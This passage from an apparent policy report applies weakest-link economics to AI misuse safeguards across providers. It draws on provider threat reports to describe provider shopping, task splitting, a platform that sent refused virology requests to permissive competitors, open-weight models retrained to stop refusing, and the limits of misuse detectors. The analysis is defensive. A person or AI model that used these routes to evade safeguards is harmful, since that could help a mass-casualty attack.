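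A person who wants a model's help with a weapon needs only one provider with weak safeguards, much as the sea needs only one weak section of a dike to cause a flood. The comparison is imperfect because the sea presses on every section at once, while a misuser has to find the weak provider. Weak safeguards also matter only if the provider's model is capable enough to help, so the weakest link is the provider with the weakest safeguards among those with capable models.

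In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks found a flaw in Hirshleifer's own example. He imagined a square island with two inhabitants, each owning half. The more nervous islander gains nothing by building a higher sea dike than his neighbour unless he also builds one along the border between them. He then stays dry whatever his neighbour does. This is wasteful, since the two islanders build five sides' worth of dike when four would surround the island, but he no longer depends on his neighbour.

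Potential victims of AI misuse can also build their own defences. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records is safer from intruders, no matter which AI provider they used. A contagious pathogen is much harder to keep out, because each patient can infect people who weren't exposed in the original attack.

### Controls in sequence and side by side

The minimum rule treats each safeguard as having a fixed strength. Real safeguards sometimes work and sometimes fail against the same person, so probabilities describe them better. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that safeguard *i* fails to stop a particular misuser, and assume for now that the failures are independent.

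A misuser has to get past every control in a sequence, whereas alternative providers keep him out only if all of them stop him. His chances of success are:

$$P_{\text{sequence}} = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$$

$$P_{\text{side by side}} = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

Adding controls in sequence can only make misuse harder, but adding capable providers can only make it easier, because a misuser needs to get past just one of them. If each control fails 10 percent of the time, a misuser who must get past three in sequence succeeds 0.1 percent of the time. A misuser who can try three providers, each with one such control, succeeds 27 percent of the time, or 65 percent of the time with ten.

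Elinor Ostrom's three fisheries had the same odds, but the most important figure there was the 0.1 percent chance that all three would fail. For defence against a mass-casualty weapon, the relevant figure is the 27 percent chance of at least one failure.

Most real defences are a mixture. Suppose the misuser also has to order DNA, and the supplier's screening misses 10 percent of dangerous orders. His chance of success then falls from 27 to 2.7 percent with three providers, and from 65 to 6.5 percent with ten. Here, a single check on every route reduces his chance of success more than a large improvement at any one provider would. The check also still works if one of the models is open-weight and he has retrained his copy to stop refusing. That model then always helps him, so the other providers' refusals make no difference, but he still has only a 10 percent chance of getting his order past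 the supplier.

Providers are rarely equally good at stopping misuse. If two of them fail 1 percent of the time and a third fails 50 percent of the time, a misuser who can try all three succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.5, or 51 percent. Making one of the strong providers perfect lowers this only to 50.5 percent. If the weak provider cuts its failure rate to 5 percent, the misuser's chance drops to 6.9 percent, and if it matches the other two, to 3 percent.

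Removing a percentage point from the weak provider's failure rate is worth about twice as much as removing one from a strong provider's. The gap in results is mainly because each strong provider has only one point left to remove, while the weak one has fifty. If the same three controls stood in sequence, all three would fail together only once in 20,000 attempts, and the weak one would do little harm.

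### What if the failures are not independent?

The assumption that providers' safeguards fail independently is convenient but probably false. Providers may train their models in similar ways, so a trick that gets past one provider's safeguards may get past another's. Misusers also differ in skill, so someone who has defeated one provider's safeguards is more likely than the average misuser to defeat the next.

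However the failures are correlated, a misuser's chance of succeeding with at least one of several providers is no lower than the largest single failure rate and no higher than the sum of the rates. If each provider fails 10 percent of the time, the chance is between 10 and 30 percent with three providers and between 10 and 100 percent with ten. If three providers fail 1, 1 and 50 percent of the time, it is between 50 and 52 percent, so whether the failures are independent hardly matters when one provider is much weaker than the rest.

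Controls in sequence are much more sensitive to correlated failures. Their joint failure rate rises from 0.1 percent to 10 percent if they always fail together. If a provider and a DNA company rely on the same flawed list of dangerous pathogens, both may miss the same pathogen, and the second check would then add nothing.

This helps with the conflict between common rules and redundancy that recurs in proposals for AI. If three providers use identical safeguards with a 10 percent failure rate, a misuser who tries all three has a 10 percent chance of success, compared with 27 percent if the safeguards fail independently. Copying a safeguard across providers therefore does no harm as long as it is at least as good as those it replaces. Differences are most valuable between successive controls, because each should catch what the previous one missed.

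The calculation also assumes only one attempt per provider. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, ten attempts at one provider have the same chance of at least one success as one attempt at each of ten providers. A provider can limit this by noticing repeated attempts and closing the account, but its competitors may not know it has done so.

### Free riding in the laboratory

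The minimum rule has the advantage of discouraging free riding. When contributions add up, a citizen can neglect his share and rely on his neighbours, but on Anarchia, a citizen who builds no dike floods his own land along with everyone else's. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, therefore argued that free riding should be lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. Their experiments strongly confirmed this when players moved one after another, but players who chose simultaneously made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal.

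If this applied to AI providers, the weakest-link problem would partly solve itself, since no provider could free-ride on the others' efforts. But Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, point out that the confirmation came from two-player games. Groups of three also do fairly well, but in larger groups contributions typically fall quickly to the minimum.

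The standard version of the game shows why numbers matter. Each player chooses a whole number from 1 to 7, which one can think of as the height of a dike. A player who chooses *k* in a group whose lowest choice is *m* earns:

$$u = 20m - 10k + 60$$

If everyone chooses 7, everyone earns 130. A player who chooses 1 earns 70 whatever the others do, and one who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 earns only 10. Suppose everyone chooses either 7 or 1. With one partner, choosing 7 earns more on average if the partner is more than 50 percent likely to choose it too. In a group of eight, each of the other seven has to be about 91 percent likely to choose 7, because a single player choosing 1 reduces the earnings of everyone who chose 7 to 10. The game often goes badly even though nobody in it wants to exploit the others.

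Researchers have tried several remedies. Cartwright and colleagues let one player in each group of four choose first, in public. Some groups followed a good example and did well, but most still did badly. Caparrós and colleagues let players form a voluntary institution in which each member proposed a contribution and all members then had to contribute the lowest amount proposed. No member had to contribute more than they wanted or risked being undercut by another. The institution stopped contributions from falling, but they stayed below the best level.

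In earlier experiments, groups did substantially better when they could exclude people, who then no longer affected the result. AI providers can expel a careless firm from an association, but they can't stop its model from helping someone build a weapon. Anarchia's citizens had the same problem, because expelling a neighbour from a committee would not raise his dike.

Stronger institutions are harder to set up as groups grow. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The Detrimental Effect of Group Size on Institution Formation*, found that attempts to form an institution with the power to punish were about 45 percent more likely to fail in larger groups, partly because of the voting rule and partly because people who had stayed out became more reluctant to change their minds.

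A clear target can help even a fairly large group cooperate. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) gave groups of ten students 20 tokens each and let them exchange non-binding pledges. Under the weakest-link rule, every student lost €15 unless all ten contributed at least a set number of tokens. When they knew the number was 15, nine groups out of ten succeeded. When they knew only that it lay between 10 and 20, the average chance of success fell to 15 percent. Under the sum rule, the same kind of uncertainty lowered the chance of success only from 60 to 50 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference.

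The average contribution under the weakest-link rule barely changed. The groups failed because a few students gave too little, and the others could not make up for it. Pledges also mattered. Without them, groups under the weakest-link rule succeeded 30 percent of the time with a known target and 2 percent of the time with an uncertain one.

Each of these treatments had only ten groups, and an experiment with tokens can't show how companies will behave. It does suggest that AI providers would find it easier to meet a stated standard than a general promise to be safe enough. But nobody knows where to set the standard for a threat that has never materialised. If a regulator set one anyway, every provider could meet it and still have defences that are too weak.

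### Unequal providers

These experiments gave everyone the same costs and the same interest in success. Identical citizens of an island all want the same height of dike, and Caparrós and Finus conclude that such players don't need an agreement. When players differ, cooperation could improve the result, but it fails unless some of them compensate others. The least interested player limits how well the group is protected, and appeals to those who already do more won't change that.

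AI providers have different incentives to invest in safeguards. A large company may spend heavily on them because a scandal would threaten its sales and attract regulators. A small firm that rents another company's model has less to lose and fewer people to do the work. It may even gain customers who are tired of other providers' refusals. On Anarchia, by contrast, a citizen who builds a low dike saves money but does not take his neighbours' business. The temptation to underinvest in protection is therefore stronger in a market than in the laboratory games.

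Differences in cost are also hard for outsiders to check. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link"* studies the case where each participant knows only its own costs, and finds that even the best equilibrium is inefficient. If a provider says it can't afford better monitoring, its competitors can't easily check whether that is true.

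One remedy is for those who care most to help those who care least. Caparrós and Finus found that well-designed payments can turn differences between players into an advantage and make an agreement that includes everyone stable. A large provider might give smaller ones its tools for detecting dangerous requests, or a government might pay for the tools. The risk is that firms will neglect their safeguards in the hope that someone else will pay to fix them.

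The law can also change a provider's incentives. Varian compared strict liability, where a party pays for the harm however careful it was, with negligence, where it pays only if its care fell below a required standard. Under the sum rule, making the party with the cheapest precautions liable can be enough. Under the minimum rule, everyone must make an effort, so strict liability is generally inadequate and the law has to set a standard of care. Each provider then has a reason to meet the standard if all the others do. This reasoning assumes that a careless provider can pay for the damage, which a small firm could not do after a mass-casualty attack.

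### Do the design principles work on someone who wants harm?

Elinor Ostrom's eight design principles describe groups whose members use a resource and want it to last. Providers partly fit this description because they all depend on public trust and on governments letting them operate, and a catastrophe caused with one company's model could make the whole industry lose both. A person who wants to release a pathogen does not depend on either.

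| Principle | Applied to providers | Applied to an outsider who wants harm |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Regulators can identify firms that run models, but not everyone who has downloaded one | He belongs to no group and can come in through any provider |
| Rules with costs in proportion to benefits | Difficult, because most of the benefit goes to strangers | He gains nothing by obeying |
| Collective choice | Providers can help write the standards they have to meet | A say in the rules would help him evade them |
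| Monitoring | Outside testers can compare safeguards | He hides his purpose, and no neighbour is watching |
| Graduated sanctions | Warnings and small fines can come before large ones | The first serious offence may be the attack |
| Cheap conflict resolution | A mediator or court can settle disputes | He has no grievance that a compromise on access would settle |
| Official recognition | Governments can give industry rules legal force | Irrelevant to him |
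| Nested enterprises | National and international bodies can cover what a single firm misses | Useful only for closing gaps he would otherwise use |

Most of the principles can do some work among providers, and hardly any have a direct hold on the misuser. The reason is that they support reciprocity. Suppose that a water producer gains *g* by secretly pumping too much, and that his neighbours respond by abandoning their agreement, which costs him *b* in every later round. If the relationship continues after each round with probability *δ*, he does better to keep the agreement when:

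$$g \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,b$$

When *δ* is 0.9, future losses are worth nine times *b*, so a small loss per round can outweigh a large gain from cheating. Good institutions raise *b* through fines and lost reputation, and raise *δ* by keeping the same people in contact. For the misuser, *b* is zero, because he receives nothing from the agreement that the others could withdraw. The condition therefore fails at every value of *δ* if he has anything to gain.

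Providers meet repeatedly, know who their competitors are and expect to stay in business. One company might warn another about a new way to evade safeguards because it hopes for a similar warning later, and it can stop sharing with a company that never reciprocates. The Ostroms' evidence is relevant to this kind of cooperation. However, withholding warnings from a careless provider may make its safeguards even easier to evade, a kind of risk that West Basin's water producers did not create when they punished a cheat.

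Some routine misusers can also lose something they value. A scammer wants to keep his accounts and income, so a suspension hurts him, and the prospect of another may make him more careful. Someone planning a single attack doesn't need the account afterwards, and if he expects to die in the attack, the threat of prison won't deter him either.

The remaining option is to make the attack fail or cost too much. Varian sketches a model of this contest in which the chance that a system holds depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. The defender pays *c* per unit of effort and gains *v* if the system holds, while the attacker pays *d* and gains *w* if it fails. If *c*/*v* is smaller than *d*/*w*, the defender does just enough to keep the attacker out, and the attacker gives up. If it is larger, the defender has to make the maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking.

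Police surveillance and checks on purchases can help by raising *d*. But *v*, the value of protection to the provider, may be small for a company that would lose little from an attack on strangers. An attacker who could choose among several providers would prefer to face that company.

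## What happens when a misuser looks for the weakest provider or splits a task?

Provider shopping means moving between AI providers to find the one with the weakest safeguards. Task splitting means spreading parts of a harmful project over several providers so that none of them sees the whole. If misusers do either, the weakest-link calculation applies in practice, and one company's careful work may do little to prevent harm. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on accounts they have banned.

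### Convenience or a way round a refusal?

Misusers increasingly appear to use several models, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The people behind a probably Russian propaganda campaign had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. Some Chinese-language users writing fraudulent emails asked ChatGPT how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could not confirm that they did so.

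Neither case is clearly provider shopping. An advertising agency might also write a script with one tool and make the film with another.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a bigger operation of the same kind. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three in four profiles were AI personas, and at least 25,000 people talked to them in two weeks. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote the personas' messages. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired, and a third model made profile pictures. Claude played the persona in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled, so refusals don't explain why the studio used the other two models.

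Moves between providers after a ban are harder to interpret. In 2024, OpenAI shut down an influence operation it called A2Z. It linked the same actor to an operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025. The ban may have driven that actor to Claude, but Axios, in *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*, took the link as a sign that the actor was using both companies' models.

The clearest case of turning to another provider after a refusal involves biology. In May 2026, Anthropic's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have looked for changes that make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The company traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developer had set it up to use a competitor's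 model for sensitive requests that Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the other AI companies affected, but the operator was back within days. The developer later changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models from the start, so customers did not have to look for a permissive provider themselves. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm, and similar research can help people design vaccines. The case shows that a request refused by one provider can be sent to another, but it does not show that a would-be attacker has used this route.

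A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) is more ambiguous. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The refusal had not stopped the campaign, but OpenAI could not tell whether another model had helped with the plan. The wider programme had hundreds of staff, who could have written the plan themselves, and it also ran Chinese models on its own computers.

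OpenAI found out only because the user came back. A provider has no record of what someone does after getting a refusal and leaving for good, so reports like these probably miss many moves to other providers. They show that misusers often combine tools for convenience and that at least some take refused requests to another provider, but no one can tell from them how often a refusal leads to a move.

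*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. Better detection may explain some of the rise, and the sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify. Even with 832 accounts, the study covers activity on Claude alone, so it can't show what these people did elsewhere before or after the ban.

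### What misusers give up by moving

Misusers also care about how capable a model is. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, and Anthropic says his stated goal was access to an unreleased version of Claude. He did not get it. An underground service called Xanthorox claimed to run its own private AI for writing malicious software, but Google's investigators found that it relied on several outside products, including Google's Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. Its operators evidently thought commercial models were worth the risk of being cut off.

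A refusal can do some good even when the misuser can go elsewhere. Anthropic describes a researcher who spent weeks using Claude to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's strongest safeguards blocked such work on its more capable models, so all the exchanges took place on its weakest class of models. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mostly clerical help, and much less help than a stronger model could have given.

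That is the company's estimate of its own safeguards. But it suggests measuring how much less a misuser can do with a model that answers than with the one that refused, which is more useful than measuring whether any model will answer. If the permissive model is nearly as good, the refusal has achieved very little.

### Why detection needs memory

Reviewing each request separately can miss harm that is visible only when the requests are considered together. In the dating-app case, no single conversation revealed the fraud. A buyer obtaining goods for Russian weapons makers used Claude for price requests and supplier searches, each of which Anthropic considered mundane on its own.

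Bayes' rule shows why a record of earlier requests helps. Let *M* mean that a user is a misuser, and let *r*ᵢ be how many times more common request *i* is among misusers than among innocent users. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, then:

$$\frac{P(M \mid \text{requests})}{1-P(M \mid \text{requests})} = \frac{P(M)}{1-P(M)} \times r_1 r_2 \cdots r_n$$

Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 is a misuser and that every *r*ᵢ is 3. After one such request, the probability that the user is a misuser is 0.03 percent, too low for any sensible provider to act on. After ten, it is about 86 percent. If two providers each see five of the ten requests, each puts the probability at 2.4 percent, although their combined records would justify an investigation. Real requests are not independent, and nobody knows the true ratios, but the same logic applies to any evidence that builds up gradually.

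In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested how much remembering a user's past requests helps to detect misuse. They simulated innocent and malicious users, each with between 10 and 400 past requests. For each user, the detector kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests and judged them together. They measured its accuracy as the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen malicious case above a randomly chosen innocent one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

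Memory raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large general-purpose model as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task. So how much memory helps depends on how well the detector can reason about the stored information. Brown and colleagues also found that a misuser who anticipates the defence can still greatly increase the number of false alarms.

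False alarms matter because misusers are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of misusers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. If 100 of a million users were misusers, it would flag 90 of them and about 10,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged users would be a misuser. A provider could use such a detector to choose cases to investigate, but it would be a very poor way to decide whom to ban.

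Guru and colleagues found that the most dangerous users often look ordinary if investigators only count their techniques. The group behind an espionage campaign in 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk users used about as many techniques. The group differed in how it linked the steps of an attack so that an AI agent could carry them out, and an investigator has to see several steps to notice this.

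The detector that Brown and colleagues tested depends on the provider being able to trace every request to the same user. That is hard within one company and harder across several. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told reporters that when people use several models, investigators get "just a glimpse" of how they are using any one of them.

### The floor set by open-weight models

A misuser who has lost access to every provider can still use the best open-weight model he can run. Safeguards at providers can therefore deny him only capabilities beyond that model's. The further open-weight models lag behind the most capable closed ones, the more those safeguards can deny him.

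Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in *How far behind are open models?* (2024) that open models lagged closed ones by about a year. In October 2025, it estimated an average lag of about three months on its index of general capabilities. The two estimates used different methods, so the difference between them does not reliably show how much the gap has closed. Both also predate the models of 2026. An average can also hide differences between subjects. An open-weight model might match its closed rivals at mathematics and still be far behind in virology, particularly if its developer left dangerous material out of the training data.

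The lag also determines how much time safeguards can give other defenders. If providers keep a dangerous new ability from misusers, other defenders have until an open-weight model gains the same ability to prepare for it. Three months may be enough for a software company to find and fix many of the flaws in its software, but it is much too short to build a vaccine factory.

Closed models may help to increase the abilities a misuser can get from the weakest provider. Anthropic accuses Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, of collecting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 and using such material to train its own models. Training of this kind can pass on a model's abilities, but it doesn't pass on the safeguards. Anthropic competes with Alibaba, and outsiders can't easily check its accusation.

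In his *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (June 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that within a year misusers would run their models locally, where AI companies could not watch them. He was partly right. A consultant used Claude to build Mali's intelligence service a surveillance system that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system runs on local models. Anthropic stopped his design work by banning his account, but the ban did not affect the system he had already delivered. Yet Anthropic's 2026 cases also include Russian spies and extortion gangs who were still using Claude, despite the risk of discovery.

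The best open-weight models are too large for an ordinary home computer, so many people who want to use one have to rent computing power or go through a company that hosts the model. A hosting company can refuse requests and keep records, much as a developer would. Someone who runs a smaller model on their own machine has more privacy, but the model is usually less helpful.

### Do people move when someone blocks them?

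Criminologists have studied a similar problem, called displacement, for decades. If police or shopkeepers make a crime harder in one place, offenders may move to another place, choose another target or commit a different crime. Prevention would be pointless if every blocked crime happened elsewhere.

Measures that make particular crimes harder usually don't push crime to other places or targets. Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009). They found displacement in 26 percent of the observations and the reverse in 27 percent, with nearby places or other targets also becoming safer. When displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than the original reduction in crime.

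In a well-known example, West Germany began in 1980 to fine motorcyclists who rode without helmets. Over the next six years, motorcycle thefts fell by about two-thirds. A thief acting on impulse was unlikely to have a helmet with him, and riding without one now attracted the police. Car thefts rose only slightly, and most of the thefts the fines prevented were not replaced by thefts of something else.

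This is encouraging for routine misuse. Some scammers will give up if a provider closes their accounts, or will at least lose time and money. But changing AI providers is much easier than learning to steal cars, and a developer can write software that switches providers automatically, as the virology platform showed. The research on street crime probably understates how many online misusers will move.

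It is also a poor guide to people who plan a single attack over months. Studies of terrorism are a better one. The United States began screening all airline passengers in January 1973, and Enders and Sandler examined the results in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993). Metal detectors reduced hijackings, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. When governments fortified embassies, attacks on embassies fell and assassinations rose. Counts of incidents can't show that the same people switched methods, but they do suggest that a determined group looks for a different way to reach its goal.

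Even so, nobody concluded that airports should remove the metal detectors. Hijackings were worth preventing, and the alternatives had their own difficulties and risks for the attackers. Similarly, a drop in the misuse an AI provider detects doesn't prove that the world is safer, because the misuse may have moved to where that provider can't count it.

If one synthetic DNA supplier turns a customer away, the customer can try another, as with AI providers. For *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT placed orders related to the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval. The orders were designed to test whether screening would detect them, and 36 of the suppliers filled them.

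Screening was voluntary in the United States at the time, and the suppliers broke no law. The test also involved experts who knew how screening works, and receiving pieces of DNA is far from having a working virus. But the test weakens the case for relying on DNA screening as a check behind every AI model. If screening is split among dozens of companies that don't compare orders, it has the same weakness as the AI providers it is supposed to back up.

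### Common minimum standards

If misusers move to the weakest provider, the obvious remedy is a common minimum standard. It would require everyone who offers a sufficiently capable model to block the same core set of dangerous requests and keep enough records to investigate suspicious accounts. The standard should cover companies that host or resell models as well as developers, because the virology platform and many of Anthropic's other cases involved an intermediary.

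A very strict standard could defeat its own purpose. The virology platform's customers were working scientists, and its developer added the fallback to a competitor's model partly because Claude's refusals annoyed them. If every major provider blocks a wide range of ordinary biology, more scientists will have a reason to use a service that does not, and their legitimate business will help that service survive.

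Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to separate legitimate research from misuse. Its safeguards let two researchers work largely unimpeded on the design of venoms and toxins, since the same molecules might become painkillers or poisons. The company concludes that the safest way to offer the most powerful biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, with tight restrictions for everyone else. A common standard could do the same, but providers would need similar restrictions and similar tests for joining a trusted programme. Otherwise, people would apply wherever the test was easiest.

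### Identity checks

Banks have to identify their customers, and AI providers could do the same for users of their models' most dangerous capabilities. Verifying identity makes a ban harder to escape. It also gives a detector the stable record of each user that Brown and colleagues assume it has.

But a provider that has checked an account holder's identity may still not know who is using the account. In one of Anthropic's cases, a political activist attacked European parties and media for a month using access he had stolen from legitimate customers, so his activity appeared to be theirs. In another, more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller used a single account. Identity checks would have to come with better protection of customers' accounts and some responsibility for resellers to know their own users.

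Identity checks also burden people who have done nothing wrong. A journalist, a dissident or someone with an embarrassing illness may have good reasons to ask some questions anonymously. Storing conversations makes this worse, because the record that lets a provider recognise a misuser also contains everyone else's private conversations. Some business customers pay for a service that keeps no record of their requests, and a provider that honours that promise can't search their conversations months later.

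Providers could limit the harm by asking for proof of identity only when someone wants to use a high-risk ability, and by keeping a short record of suspicious requests instead of everything a person has written. This would leave most users alone, but it would also leave gaps, since requests that turn out to matter may have looked innocent at the time.

### Sharing signals about abusive accounts

Task splitting hides part of a misuser's activity from each provider, but providers can recover some of that information by warning each other, and in some cases they already do. Anthropic found a network of fake political accounts in Kenya after OpenAI tipped it off about someone who had returned to OpenAI's service after a ban. OpenAI connected A2Z to the later operation because Anthropic had published a detailed report. After the dating-app investigation, Anthropic gave the other AI companies details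 of how the studio had used their models.

These examples show that sharing information helps investigators find accounts, but they don't show that it prevents harm. The Kenyan network had reached hardly anyone when Anthropic removed it, and the virology platform recovered within days of a joint response. A warning that arrives after weeks of investigation may still help disrupt a propaganda campaign, but it may come too late to stop a misuser who needed only a few answers.

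The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' association, provides a more regular channel. In March 2025, its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed another channel, the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). It would circulate warnings about AI security among operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. As proposed, it would mainly serve the potential targets of attacks. To help counter provider shopping, it would also need to collect signals from AI companies and pass them to others.

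A false alarm becomes more serious when companies share it. A virology student wrongly banned by one provider can go to another, but if every provider acts on the same warning, she may lose access to all of them without knowing who accused her or how to appeal. Providers should therefore share warnings only from cases that a person has investigated, state how strong the evidence is, and let warnings expire if nobody confirms them. Under European data protection law, a company also needs a legal basis for passing on personal data and should pass on no more than the purpose requires.

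Competition law also limits how companies can cooperate. Rivals who agree on which customers to refuse may appear to be organising a boycott, and they could use safety meetings to discuss prices or release dates. American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise such concerns. A warning about a new hacking tool fits that description better than a list of people who ask about pathogens. It is safer for companies to share evidence and each decide for itself what to do about an account. This also preserves some of the independence that polycentric theory values, because one company's mistake does not automatically bind the rest.

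The most serious limit is the Forum's membership. Its members already had the best scores on the White House commitments, so the firms exchanging warnings were the ones that seemed to be doing the most anyway. A small host, an underground reseller or a developer in a rival country may not belong, and the members may not trust it with sensitive information if it asks to join. Yet people the members have banned are most likely to turn to companies like these.

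## Can many centres learn when disasters are rare?

Companies that warn each other about a banned account pass on something that one of them has already seen. Polycentric theory makes a larger claim about learning, which is that many centres will find better rules than a single authority would. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, gives the fullest argument for it. She treats every new policy as an experiment that may fail, because nobody can work out the best rules in advance. A situation in which people share a resource has seven components, such as who takes part, what they know and what they may do. If officials considered only five changes to each, they would have 5⁷, or 78,125, situations to compare. (The paper prints 75,525.)

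The argument then is that centres try different rules, the results differ, other centres find out about them, and the better rules spread. In her later article on climate change, Ostrom describes part of this process in London, which charged drivers £8 to enter the centre during business hours. Traffic moved faster and buses became more reliable. Representatives of 18 large cities visited London in October 2005 and looked at the results.

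On this account, a single authority learns more slowly because it must try each change everywhere at once and rarely revises it soon afterwards. With many centres, people who move to a new town bring their old rules, and traders notice when their neighbours are doing better.

Ostrom attached several conditions to this. The systems have to be "relatively separable", so that a failed experiment harms only the place that tried it. If rules change too fast, people learn little from each one, and if the effects take years to appear, a bad rule may look like a good one. Where experiments can go badly wrong, people may also stop experimenting and keep whatever has worked so far.

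Even frequent results, such as a fishery's catch, can be hard to interpret. When Maine's lobster stocks were very low in the late 1920s, the state threatened to close the fishery and backed the local gangs' enforcement. By the late 1930s, more fishers were complying and the stocks had recovered, but Ostrom notes that nobody can show that one caused the other.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose that 20 AI providers each have a 0.1 percent chance per year of enabling a disaster, and that these chances are independent. If *p* is the yearly chance, *n* the number of providers and *T* the number of years, the chance of at least one disaster is:

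$$1-(1-p)^{nT}$$

Over ten years this comes to about 18 percent, which is a high risk for something that could kill thousands of people. But there is still an 82 percent chance that no disaster happens and the providers have none to compare.

Ten quiet years at 20 providers make 200 centre-years. To see how much they prove, one can ask how high *p* could be before such a clean record became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5 percent, the upper bound after *N* clean centre-years is the value of *p* that solves:

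$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

For 200 centre-years, the bound is about 1.5 percent a year, so the record is compatible with a design whose yearly risk is 1 percent, ten times the true figure. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 centre-years without a disaster, or 150 years with 20 providers.

A decade without a disaster is still some evidence that the providers use the safer design. It has an 82 percent chance of occurring if every provider uses the 0.1 percent design and a 13 percent chance if every provider uses the 1 percent design. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now be about 86 percent confident that the providers use the safer one. That leaves about a 14 percent chance that the risk is ten times higher, which is a lot to accept when the harm could be this large.

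Variety, which the learning argument depends on, makes the problem worse. The more designs the providers try, the less experience they gather with each:

| How 20 providers spend ten clean years | Centre-years per design | Upper bound on each design's yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| All use one design | 200 | 1.5% |
| Two designs, ten providers each | 100 | 3% |
| Four designs, five providers each | 50 | 6% |
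| Every provider has its own design | 10 | 26% |

Now suppose that ten providers use the 0.1 percent design and ten use the 1 percent design. Over ten years, there is a 33 percent chance that neither fails, so nobody finds out which is better. There is a 57 percent chance that only the worse design fails, in which case the comparison gives the right answer, at the price of at least one disaster. In about 4 percent of cases only the better design fails, and everyone learns the wrong lesson. (In the rest, both fail.)

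Centres could learn much faster about fraud, because it is far more common than disasters. If one design let through 10 frauds per provider each year and the other 100, ten providers using the first design would see about 8 frauds in total in the first month, while ten using the second would see about 83. Many centres could compare their results and copy the better design within the year.

The calculation also makes two assumptions that favour the providers. It holds each design's risk constant for ten years, although providers replace their models much more often and attackers change their methods. It also starts from a known probability. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, recalls the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can calculate and insure against, and uncertainty, which they can't. The chance that a given model will help someone commit mass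 murder is clearly a case of uncertainty.

### When is trial and error acceptable?

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that societies become safer mainly by making mistakes and recovering from them. *Searching for Safety* contrasts this strategy, which he calls resilience, with anticipation, which means trying to prevent harm before it occurs. In Short's summary of the book, decentralised trial and error builds resilience, while anticipation needs slow, central regulation. Defending resilience therefore comes close to defending many centres.

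Wildavsky argues that a ban on new risks also prevents people from discovering new benefits, including ways to reduce old dangers. Under his "rule of sacrifice", a system stays stable only if its parts take risks and some of them fail. On Ostrom's coast, for example, when one fishery collapses under a bad rule, the others avoid that rule.

Wildavsky did allow exceptions, preferring anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Ten years earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that a society in which the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe would need to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover.

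These two exceptions conflict in the case of an AI-assisted attack with a pathogen. Nobody can predict the attack well, which favours resilience, but society may not recover from it in any reasonable sense, which favours anticipation. The second consideration should count for more because the rule of sacrifice assumes that the part that takes the risk also suffers the harm. But a provider that experiments with weaker safeguards keeps its customers and revenue while people who never agreed to the experiment catch the disease.

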